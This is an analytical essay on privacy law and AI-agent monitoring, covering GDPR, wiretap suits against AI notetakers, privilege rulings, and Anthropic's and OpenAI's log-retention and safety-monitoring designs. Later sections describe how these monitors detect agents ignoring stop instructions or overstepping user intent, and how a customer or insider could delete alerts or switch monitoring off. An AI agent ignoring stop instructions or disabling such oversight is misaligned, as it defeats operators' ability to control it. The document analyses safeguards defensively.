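A firm that fails this step may add safeguards and repeat it. But measures that the GDPR already requires, such as encrypting the log or restricting who may open it, don't count. The firm could go further, for example by deleting a person's data from the log on request without asking for a reason.

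PPC Land, a marketing-news site, reports that most controllers in an EDPB digest of decided cases failed at the balancing step. Cases that reach a regulator aren't a fair sample of all companies, but this suggests that regulators do not treat the balancing test as a formality. The test depends on the circumstances of each case, so a regulator could also weigh the firm's three designs differently.

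### Health data needs a second justification

Even if a firm passes the balancing test, Article 9 bans it from processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These include explicit consent, a substantial public interest laid down in law, and necessity for legal claims, but not legitimate interests or network security. The EDPB stresses that a controller needs both a lawful basis and an exception.

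The firm can use the exception for legal claims when its agent reads the passenger's report to work on the client's case. It is much less certain whether the exception also covers a security log that happens to contain the report. The firm could argue that keeping the report safe is part of using it, and that otherwise Article 32 would require monitoring that Article 9 forbids. A critic would answer that the firm keeps the log to monitor the agent, not to win the claim. The firm's argument seems convincing for a small log that it soon deletes, but it weakens the longer the firm keeps the full text.

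An AI provider would find it harder to justify storing prompts for its own purposes, because it isn't pursuing the client's claim. The solicitor can't give explicit consent for the passenger. The provider also can't easily argue that it never wanted health data, because the Court of Justice asks whether the data can reveal something about a person's health, whatever the controller intended.

The most promising precedent for providers may be a 2019 case about Google's search results. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, this meant the ban applied only after someone asked the search engine to remove a link. A provider is in a similar position because other people choose what sensitive data to send it. But the provider itself decides to keep a copy and search it for misuse,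 and it is unclear whether the court would be as lenient about that.

### Logs that nobody can change

A common way to detect tampering with logs is to store with each entry a hash, or short mathematical fingerprint, of the entry before it. If anybody changes or removes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. But Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, and erasing an entry causes the same mismatch as tampering with it.

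The passenger can require the firm to erase her data if it had no lawful basis for keeping the data or no longer needs it. If the firm relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and it must then delete the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. The firm can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or a law requires it to keep the data. A company with a high-risk AI system could therefore refuse to delete a required log entry during the first six months.

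These exceptions reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Article 17 has no exception for a firm that has built a log from which it can't delete anything. Even if nobody asks for erasure, the firm has to delete personal data once the retention period ends. An unchangeable log is therefore lawful only if it is temporary or if the personal data is stored somewhere else. The firm could, for instance, seal each day's records against alteration and destroy the whole day's file after 30 days. But if it had to delete the passenger's entry on the tenth day, it would need one of the technical methods that remove content but leave the rest of the log verifiable.

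The closest official guidance is about blockchains, which are shared databases built so that nobody can rewrite old entries. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the board's main advice to companies is to avoid putting any personal data on the chain. For an agent log, this would mean keeping messages in an ordinary database that permits deletion and putting only their hashes in the permanent record.

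The hash left behind may not be anonymous. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but someone who suspects that the missing message was "passenger has epilepsy" can hash those words and check for a match. Short, predictable messages are easy to test this way, while a ten-page report is practically impossible to guess. The London law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final guidelines for giving too little help on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

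In *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people but not for one that can't. By that reasoning, a hash might be anonymous to an outside auditor but still be personal data for the law firm, which has the passenger's report in its case file and could link the hash to it by hashing the report again. The firm might then have to delete the hash as well, although the auditor needs it to check the log.

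## What is owed to people who never agreed to monitoring?

The passenger in the law firm example never accepted any terms of service. Neither the solicitor nor the firm can agree to monitoring on her behalf, so neither has the authority to let a reviewer read her diagnosis.

Some companies make users responsible for getting consent. Otter.ai sells software that records and transcribes meetings, and its policy leaves customers to get consent from co-workers, friends and other third parties, according to *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), an article by the US law firm ZwillGen. Such a clause may help decide who pays if somebody sues, but it doesn't ensure that customers ask for consent.

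### Telling a stranger

The GDPR lets the firm process some data without the passenger's consent. But because the firm got her data from someone else, Article 14 generally requires it to tell her who the firm is, where the data came from, what it uses the data for and on what legal basis, who receives the data, how long it will keep it, and what rights she has. It must do this within a month, or by the time it first discloses the data to another recipient if that is sooner. The GDPR's definition of a recipient includes processors such as the AI provider. Read literally, this means the firm must notify her before the agent sends her report to the model, which happens a second or two after the agent opens the email.

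In practice the firm will look for an exception to the duty to notify her. One applies if she already has the information, if a law expressly requires the firm to obtain or disclose the data and protects her interests, or if the firm must keep the data confidential under a legal duty of professional secrecy. Professional secrecy will often cover a lawyer's files, and for good reason. If a client asks a solicitor about divorce and mentions her husband's illness, notifying the husband would reveal that she had seen a lawyer.

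Notice is also not required where it is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A controller that uses this exception must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information. An AI provider that keeps prompts for its own misuse checks would probably rely on this exception. To notify the passenger, it would have to search her medical report for a name, match the name to a real person and find her address, which would be more intrusive than leaving the report alone. The companies furthest from her therefore have the strongest grounds for not telling her, even though she is least likely to think of them.

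The passenger can also ask who received her data. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are generally entitled to know the specific recipients, not just what kinds of company they are. Asking the law firm could lead her to its AI provider and the compensation company, unless professional secrecy stands in the way, but she would have to suspect the firm before she thought to ask it.

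### Laws against eavesdropping

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications on public networks and services, which since 2020 have included webmail and messaging apps. Article 5 requires member states to stop outsiders from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting messages and their metadata without "the consent of the users concerned", unless a law authorises it. Article 5 is stricter than the GDPR because outsiders can't avoid asking for consent by showing that their legitimate interests pass a balancing test.

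But the directive protects the people who communicate rather than the people they discuss. The passenger neither sent nor received the client's email, so Article 5 gives her very little protection. The client sent the email, but it had already arrived when the agent opened it, and recipients can generally use software to read their own mail. The directive matters more when an agent joins a live call, because the person at the other end is also a user.

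American wiretap law also fails to protect people who are discussed in a conversation but don't take part in it. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows an interception if one party to the conversation consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California and several other states require every party's consent, at least for confidential conversations. If a firm's agent records a phone call with a witness, the firm's own consent is normally enough under federal law, but in California the witness has to agree as well. Neither rule requires the consent of a third person whose illness they discuss.

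The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) has separate sections on reading messages in transit and on recording confidential conversations. Another section covers mobile and cordless calls, whether or not they are confidential. People can claim $5,000 for each violation without proving a financial loss, which makes the act attractive for class actions.

The federal act also exempts companies that provide a communication service and intercept messages in the ordinary course of their business. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a caller complained that RingCentral, which supplied the phone service for dental clinics, had used AI to transcribe and analyse her calls. In January 2026, an Illinois federal judge dismissed the claim under this exemption because RingCentral sold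 an AI-powered phone service, so the listening was an essential part of that service. The judge left the caller free to try again.

This reasoning oddly lets a company strengthen its defence by building the listening into its main product, but it might not help a separate monitoring company that analyses calls carried by somebody else.

### When a vendor counts as an eavesdropper

A company that records its own call is a party to the conversation, not an eavesdropper. An outside vendor whose software does the recording is harder to classify. Federal courts in California have used two tests. Under the extension test, the vendor is treated as the company's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the vendor is an outsider if it *could* use the conversation for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

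*Ambriz v. Google* is the leading case on AI call assistants. Misael Ambriz called Verizon, a phone company that used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024) describes the allegations that a virtual agent answered first and that, when a human took over, Google's software kept listening so that it could advise the human. A judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2024, but on 10 February 2025 the court allowed a revised version to continue. ZwillGen reports that the court rejected all four of Google's defences to the wiretapping claim. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the court adopted the capability test and found it plausible that Google could use the calls for its own benefit.

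The judge did not find that Google broke the law. When a defendant asks for dismissal at this stage, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The plaintiffs have since changed their complaint, and in September 2026 Google was asking the court to dismiss a third amended complaint about the same product (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026)).

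Other judges have followed *Ambriz*. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) covers a case in which a woman ordered a pizza from Domino's and gave her card details to what she thought was an employee but was an AI system run by ConverseNow. Her claims survived under the capability test. In November 2025 another court allowed a claim against Invoca, which analyses customer calls, although those plaintiffs also alleged that Invoca actually used the data for itself.

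The capability test seems reasonable at the start of a lawsuit, when a caller can't see what a vendor does with her recording. It would be too broad as a final rule, because almost any company that runs software on its own servers could copy the data that passes through them. It would also give vendors little reason to keep a promise not to reuse recordings, since keeping it might not reduce their liability.

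Meeting recorders can capture people who never chose the software. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee ruled on claims against Otter.ai, which argued that it only did what the meeting's host told it to. She let the eavesdropping claim continue because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own AI (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). She also let a federal wiretap claim and a claim about voice data proceed, and dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). Several plaintiffs had failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026).

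In a newer suit, against the notetaker Granola, the plaintiff's position is closer to the passenger's. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, report that she never used Granola or accepted its terms, but alleges that another participant's copy recorded her. Granola doesn't join a call as a visible participant, and it advertised on its website that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The federal part of her claim may be weak because the person running Granola presumably consented. Barnes & Thornburg, in *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, doubts that the exception for wrongful purposes would help her. The plaintiff lives in Florida, which would make it harder to build a nationwide case on California's statutes alone.

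Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a real injury. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2025 that routine website tracking caused no actual harm. Another California judge dismissed a suit over Google's alleged spying on users' email, chats and video calls through its Gemini assistant (Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). The plaintiffs were too vague about what Google had accessed and how it might harm them, but the judge allowed them to amend the complaint. Judge Lee, however, accepted that recording and keeping private conversations without consent was an injury.

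These cases concern spoken conversations, but most agent traffic is text. A user who types a prompt is writing to the provider's model, so it is hard to call the provider an eavesdropper. The risk is greatest when an agent talks to people live and an outside monitoring company receives a copy. If that company can train its detection software on the calls, a Californian on the line could make much the same argument as Ambriz.

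### Lawyers' secrets

Some information carries a stronger duty of confidentiality than ordinary personal data. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. Work-product protection separately covers material prepared for a lawsuit. If an AI provider's right to keep or review prompts cancels either protection, a law firm's choice of software could expose a client's secret even though she never agreed to that risk.

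In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York fraud case, Judge Rakoff (2026) considered this question. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's model Claude to work out his defence, though his lawyers had not told him to. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

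Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, so these weren't lawyer-client communications. They weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect prompts and responses, train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. And Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, though Rakoff called this a closer question. In a footnote, Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Rakoff also rejected work-product protection, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not show his lawyers' strategy.

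Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in interpreting the decision to mean that such chats can never be privileged. Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude could count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use, which is closer to the solicitor's situation.

Other courts have been more protective, mostly of work product. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) and Kelly, Pencook and colleagues' *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026).

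| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the AI | Work-product protection? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan, 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *United States v. Heppner*, New York, 17 February | A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado, 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but he had to name the AI tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas, 3 June | A non-lawyer who headed the plaintiff company | Mostly, but the company had to list the other side's material it had shared |
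| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, Florida, 21 October | A defendant | Only for documents shown to be preparation for the lawsuit |

The conflict is smaller than it looks because privilege depends on confidentiality, while a party normally loses work-product protection only by giving the material to an opponent, which an AI company isn't, or by making it much likelier that an opponent will get it. Kelly and colleagues also point out that all the decisions up to June came from trial courts.

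Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, challenged the reasoning behind Rakoff's point about confidentiality. She observed that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that Gmail users have not given up all privacy as a result. She has the better argument on this point, because lawyers could hardly use webmail if a provider's ability to read stored text were enough to destroy confidentiality. Rakoff's objection is stronger where the provider's terms also let it train on the text and disclose it voluntarily.

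None of these rulings decides whether a business contract that forbids training but allows misuse reviews would preserve privilege. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that business services meet the confidentiality requirement, but that privilege claims by employees who consult them without a lawyer would still fail on Rakoff's other grounds. The solicitor's firm is probably fairly safe if its contract is strict, but it can't be as sure about the compensation company's provider, whose terms it has never seen.

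### Other people's secrets

Dominguez Braswell was much stricter about information belonging to the other side. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer, could expect some privacy for his own notes. But the employer had given him confidential documents for the case, and she barred both sides from putting such material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited it from storing or using the material to train its model. The contract must also prohibit the provider from sharing the material except where essential to the service, and then only with companies bound by equally strict terms. It must require the provider to delete the material on request, and the person using the tool must keep written proof of these terms.

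She acknowledged that the order ruled out most cheap AI tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. The order is still a good model for the passenger's report. Morgan could take risks with his own strategy, but he had received the employer's documents for a limited purpose and had no right to take the same risks with them. The law firm's agent would not have met the order's conditions when it forwarded the report, because the firm had no proof of what the second provider would do with it.

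Medical confidentiality can also be lost as a record changes hands. The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, most doctors, health insurers and the companies that process records for them. It generally doesn't bind a car insurer or the lawyer who receives a report from one. EU law is stronger because its restrictions on health data apply to almost any organisation that holds it. Courts in England and Ireland also recognise a duty of confidence that can bind someone who receives information they know is confidential, such as a medical report, even without a contract.

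Patients can also be monitored during the medical visit itself. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California lawsuits over "ambient AI", which records a visit and drafts the doctor's notes. The patients allege that nobody asked for their consent and that the notes falsely said they had given it. If that is true, an auditor who checked only the records would wrongly conclude that the patients had consented.

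Companies normally share trade secrets under contract. Suppose a supplier gives a manufacturer a formula under an agreement that names who may see it. If the manufacturer's agent includes the formula in a prompt, and the agreement doesn't cover AI providers, the manufacturer may be in breach even if nobody at the provider reads it. The supplier could lose more than it would recover in a lawsuit, since the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. King & Spalding expects *Heppner* to have significant implications for trade secrets. An opponent might argue that the formula stopped being secret when it was sent to a company with loose confidentiality terms, though it would be harsh to hold a customer's carelessness against a supplier that had imposed proper restrictions.

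### Monitoring on her behalf

The passenger would probably not be better off if nobody inspected the agent's traffic. Of the eight copies in the law firm example, only three were made for monitoring: the gateway log and the two providers' abuse-monitoring logs. The other five would exist anyway. A gateway that blocked the message to the compensation company would have prevented three copies, including one of the abuse-monitoring logs.

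If monitoring revealed a leak likely to put her at high risk, the GDPR would require the firm to tell her directly. She would need that warning to ask the companies involved to delete her report. Closer monitoring of OpenAI's test agents would also have helped Hugging Face's staff, who were third parties too.

But this argument justifies only inspection that protects the passenger. A provider's filter for weapons or hacking probably wouldn't flag a medical report being sent to a compensation firm. Storing the report for a year to improve that filter doesn't help her either. The firm could ask whether she would agree to a particular check if somebody explained it to her. She might well accept software that stops her diagnosis from leaving the firm.

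### Safeguards that serve both interests

The simplest protection is to send less personal information. If the agent searches the legal database for "compensation for epilepsy after a collision" without the passenger's name or the date of the accident, the query and any log of it reveal much less about her. The firm should check for unnecessary personal details before the message leaves its systems, and a routine check needn't save the text.

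If the firm is allowed to notify the passenger, it can often do so with little effort. It will probably write to her or her lawyer about the claim at some point, and it could mention in that letter that it uses outside AI services and checks their traffic. This may come too late to comply strictly with Article 14, but it would tell her whom to ask. A public notice can cover people the firm never contacts.

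On a live call, an agent should identify itself and announce any recording or outside analysis before the other person says anything confidential. It should also offer a way to continue without either. Farley and Saladrigas caution that a general warning that "this call may be recorded" may not be enough if another company is analysing the call as it happens.

Companies that do the monitoring should not use what they collect for their own purposes. This is also in their legal interest, because the rulings against Otter and Invoca both rested partly on allegations that the vendor used conversations for itself. A contract can forbid such use, but under the capability test a vendor is safer if it is technically unable to reuse the data. The firm should require the same terms of every company its agent may contact, as Dominguez Braswell's order does, and block the agent from contacting any company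 that does not accept them.

Privileged material needs a separate review process. In Heppner's case, the prosecutors agreed to set the disputed documents aside unread until the judge had ruled. A provider could similarly seal a law firm's flagged conversations and let a lawyer at the firm review them first. If the firm itself were the suspect, the provider would need an independent lawyer instead.

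The firm should also tell the passenger if it confirms that her report went somewhere it shouldn't have, even when the risk falls below the legal threshold, unless its duty to the client prevents this. Writing to everyone whose details a reviewer sees would be impractical, because the Dublin firm's filter would send its reviewer about 5,000 harmless messages a year, and many of the people named in them would be hard to trace. Confirmed leaks should be far rarer, and the people affected have much more reason to want a letter.

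## Should the provider or the customer hold the logs?

In the law firm example, zero data retention (ZDR) would have removed the AI provider's two copies of the passenger's medical report. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models. Business customers complained, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had systems in which the customer stores the conversations and the provider's software searches them. Both companies thought somebody had to store the text, but they disagreed about who should have it and whose staff could read it.

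### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps every prompt and response for 30 days, even if the customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. The rule took effect on 9 June and first covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against hacking and biological misuse, so that Anthropic can sell it more widely. The rule also applies to later models of similar ability, and by December it covered six models.

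Most of Anthropic's customers noticed no change, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations. A business with ZDR could turn on storage for one workspace and leave it off for the others. The law firm could have used Fable 5 for its marketing and an older model for its clients' files.

Anthropic's main reason for keeping logs was to catch attacks spread over many requests, and it later cited stolen credentials as well. Both are good reasons to keep some logs, but neither explains why Anthropic chose 30 days rather than seven or 90.

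Under the original policy, Anthropic's employees could open a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using software that stopped them from copying or exporting the text. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened one. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

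The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is looser in places. It refers to "potential harm" instead of potential serious harm, gives a flag as only one example of what may lead to human review, and no longer mentions the software that prevented copying. Perhaps only the wording has changed, but a customer can't tell from the page. Customers who rely on a provider's policy take the risk that the provider will change it.

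### What customers objected to

In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described complaints from more than 100 business customers. One complaint was about paperwork. If a bank lets another company store sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and check that the company stores and audits the data properly.

Another complaint was about who reads the data. Many of these businesses have rules about who may see legally privileged documents, inside information or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should check an alarm, but wanted one of their own trained staff to do it, since even one approved reviewer at Anthropic could be unacceptable.

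The second complaint is stronger. Paperwork costs money, but companies deal with it whenever they hire a cloud provider. Vendors can also sometimes store confidential data. Anthropic's separate arrangement for organisations that handle American patients' records permits storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs. But a lawyer's duty of confidence limits who may learn the secret. If Anthropic's reviewer opens the solicitor's conversation, a stranger learns something the client told her lawyer, however securely Anthropic stored it.

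### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with Anthropic's rule. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, described the launch as OpenAI's chance to outdo a rival whose policy had angered some customers.

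The version for customers with ZDR works like this:

1. The customer gets OpenAI's approval and sets up storage that it controls.
2. Its agent sends a request. OpenAI's servers process the request in readable form, and the older safety checks examine it by itself.
3. An automated monitor watches for possible misuse. According to Сизов, once something triggers the monitor, it captures the interactions for analysis across sessions. The content remains on the customer's infrastructure.
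4. Automated systems examine related interactions together. They look for things like repeated attempts to get round a safeguard, accounts that work together, or an agent that ignores an instruction to stop.
5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
6. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversations in its own systems, and can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

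OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI itself would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. It promised that its staff would have no copy of those keys, but its monitoring software would still have to read the text.

The system is for business customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that ordinary ChatGPT subscribers never had zero data retention and that their data settings did not change.

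In August, OpenAI remarked that some providers had begun to require customers to let them retain sensitive content. But OpenAI reserves a similar power in its own documentation, which says it may notify a particular customer in writing that the customer can no longer use a model under zero data retention (ZDR). The customer can then end up in one of two modes.

Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own systems, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. The logs may include flagged content and "a sample of requests", so OpenAI might store a request containing the passenger's report even if the law firm did nothing suspicious.

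OpenAI may use Safety Retention when it considers doing so reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. All other content stays under the customer's existing arrangement.

OpenAI's approach is still narrower than the rule Anthropic introduced in June, because it applies to individual customers instead of everyone who uses a model. But it gives each customer less certainty, because OpenAI can withdraw ZDR by letter, even from a law firm that has promised it to clients.

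### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from businesses. The title slightly overstates the change. The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but in their own cloud accounts.

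Banks had a good deal of influence on the design. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks spent months working on it with Anthropic. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

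EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was available. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule so that it could monitor activity across requests, but these customers could use the models without that monitoring. Anthropic may have judged that well-known banks were unlikely to be running hacking campaigns, and it may also have worried about losing them to OpenAI. Either way, it evidently didn't consider full retention essential for every customer.

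Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described the public beta:

1. The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Google, chooses who may open it, turns on audit logging and encrypts the data with its own key.
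2. The agent's prompts and the model's responses go into that storage. Anthropic and its cloud partners say they keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. When the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a Safety Case, a report that contains neither prompts nor responses.
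5. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case from its storage or through a software interface, and investigates.

Leaving the conversations out of the Safety Case is sensible because companies often feed alerts into security tools that many employees and outside contractors can open, and the solicitor's prompts would otherwise go with them. The law firm's investigator still needs the text, but has to open the encrypted store to read it, and the firm can record each time this happens.

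When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring, and the data stays within that company's environment. Support for Microsoft's service was still to come in November.

### The designs compared

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* proposes that AI companies give anyone who sends them private data clear answers about where they store it, how long they keep it and what they do with it. The table adds a few more questions.

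| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's Private Retention | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the text? | With Anthropic, or the cloud company that runs the model | Customer's storage | OpenAI's storage | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview; later documentation mentions only encryption | Customer, if it chooses to |
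| How long does it last? | 30 days | OpenAI's data documentation gives no period | Normally up to 30 days | As long as the customer's own policy allows |
| Who gets alerts? | Anthropic | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | OpenAI gets a limited signal | Customer |
| Who may read flagged text? | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | Customer's staff |
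| Who pays for storage? | Presumably the provider | Customer | Presumably OpenAI | Customer; Anthropic adds no charge |
| Main exceptions | Flagged text, legal duties | Suspected child-abuse images, ineligible features | Suspected child-abuse images, legal duties | Legal duties, ineligible features, possibly flagged text |

The parts of EFS are optional. For example, a customer can turn off review by Anthropic's staff without moving its data, so the law firm's client can't tell where her email is stored just from hearing "we use EFS."

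Letting the law firm choose how long to keep the text could also cause trouble. If it deletes everything after a day, the monitor can't recognise an attack spread over a week. If it keeps everything for a year, it has created the full recording that would usually fail the GDPR's balancing test.

In the law firm example, the original ZDR left six copies of the passenger's material. The 30-day rule and EFS would each add a seventh, which the provider would hold under the 30-day rule and the law firm would hold under EFS. An extra copy at the law firm is better for the passenger than one at another company, but worse than no extra copy. "Zero data retention" now means that the provider doesn't retain the data, so a company that has promised its clients that nobody will store their prompts can't keep that promise with EFS.

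Moving the log to the customer may not end the provider's legal responsibility either, because Anthropic still decides what its monitor looks for. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the EU's Court of Justice held that organisations can be jointly responsible for processing personal data even if one of them has no access to it.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Even the original form of ZDR had exceptions. OpenAI scans customers' uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for human review, whatever arrangement the customer has, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse. This exception is narrow and easy to defend, but a classifier mistake could expose an innocent picture, such as a photograph of a child's injuries in a solicitor's file.

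Anthropic's main exception is much broader. *API and data retention* warns that if Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. Read literally, the warning also covers EFS, since Anthropic calls it "EFS ZDR". That seems to conflict with Anthropic's promise to keep no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. The warning may date from the older arrangement. Before a law firm sends a client's file, it should make sure its contract states whether the exception applies to EFS.

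Anthropic also retains the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR. Like OpenAI's labels, these disclose something about the conversation.

More exceptions apply to agents than to chatbots, because many of the features that make agents convenient depend on storage. OpenAI's interfaces for hosted agents, stored conversations and uploaded files aren't eligible for ZDR, and the hosted-agent interface stores working data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Managed Agents, keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. It isn't eligible for ZDR when Anthropic hosts it, and it doesn't run sessions under EFS. The connector that Anthropic's servers use to contact a customer's tool servers isn't eligible for ZDR either.

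A firm can generally have zero data retention (ZDR) if it runs the agent's loop on its own machine and sends the model one request at a time, but usually not if it rents a finished agent from the provider.

It is also easy to use a feature that ZDR does not cover by accident, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its systems to block such features. For instance, recent versions of its web search tool filter results by running code on Anthropic's servers, where data can remain for up to 30 days. ZDR does not cover these versions unless a developer changes a setting. A solicitor who asks her agent to look something up would not know that the search was not covered. An organisation should therefore keep a list of permitted features and have its gateway reject requests that use any others.

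OpenAI says that data sent to an MCP server is subject to that server's retention policy, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion for outside tools and websites. No agreement between the law firm and its own AI provider can therefore cover the four copies held by the legal database company, the compensation company and the compensation company's AI provider.

### When the customer is the problem

Customer custody keeps confidential text away from the provider's staff, which is what the banks wanted. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model.

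Suppose a small software company uses its agents to break into competitors' systems. It holds the logs, and under EFS it also receives the Safety Case, which warns it that software has detected the activity. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that flags go to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them, but not what Anthropic itself learns or when it would cut off such a customer. OpenAI's design is better in this respect, because OpenAI receives a signal that the customer can't suppress.

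Both companies restrict their systems to customers they consider eligible, which should exclude many criminals, but the wrongdoer may be a single employee of an eligible customer. If she can manage the storage account, she can delete the evidence or the alert about it. The customer's security team should keep the logs in a separate account that the people who run the agents can't change. The provider also has to notice if the logs stop arriving or the customer withdraws the key. Otherwise a customer could turn off the monitoring and keep using the model.

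OpenAI's limited signal also has a drawback, which is that a category and a severity give OpenAI little information to act on. If a security consultant's agent is testing a client's network with permission, OpenAI might receive the signal "cyberattack, high severity", which would describe a real attack equally well. OpenAI can suspend the account and stop legitimate work, or leave it running and risk allowing an attack. The consultant can share the conversations to show that the work is legitimate, but they contain details of the client's unfixed security holes. OpenAI describes this sharing as the customer's choice, but a business whose agents have just stopped working may feel it has little choice, and the client whose secrets are in the logs has no say.

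That problem becomes worse if most alarms are false. Provider staff who can read flagged text clear innocent people as well as catch guilty ones. If the provider's staff can't read it, customers with nobody to review alarms themselves lose that check.

### When the customer has nobody to look

Wells Fargo has a security department, but the law firm in Dublin may have one IT manager who also maintains its equipment. If the provider's monitor raised as many false alarms as the firm's own filter would, about 20 a day, checking them at five minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes a day. The person checking them would also need to understand both hacking and legal privilege, and might have to investigate a senior partner.

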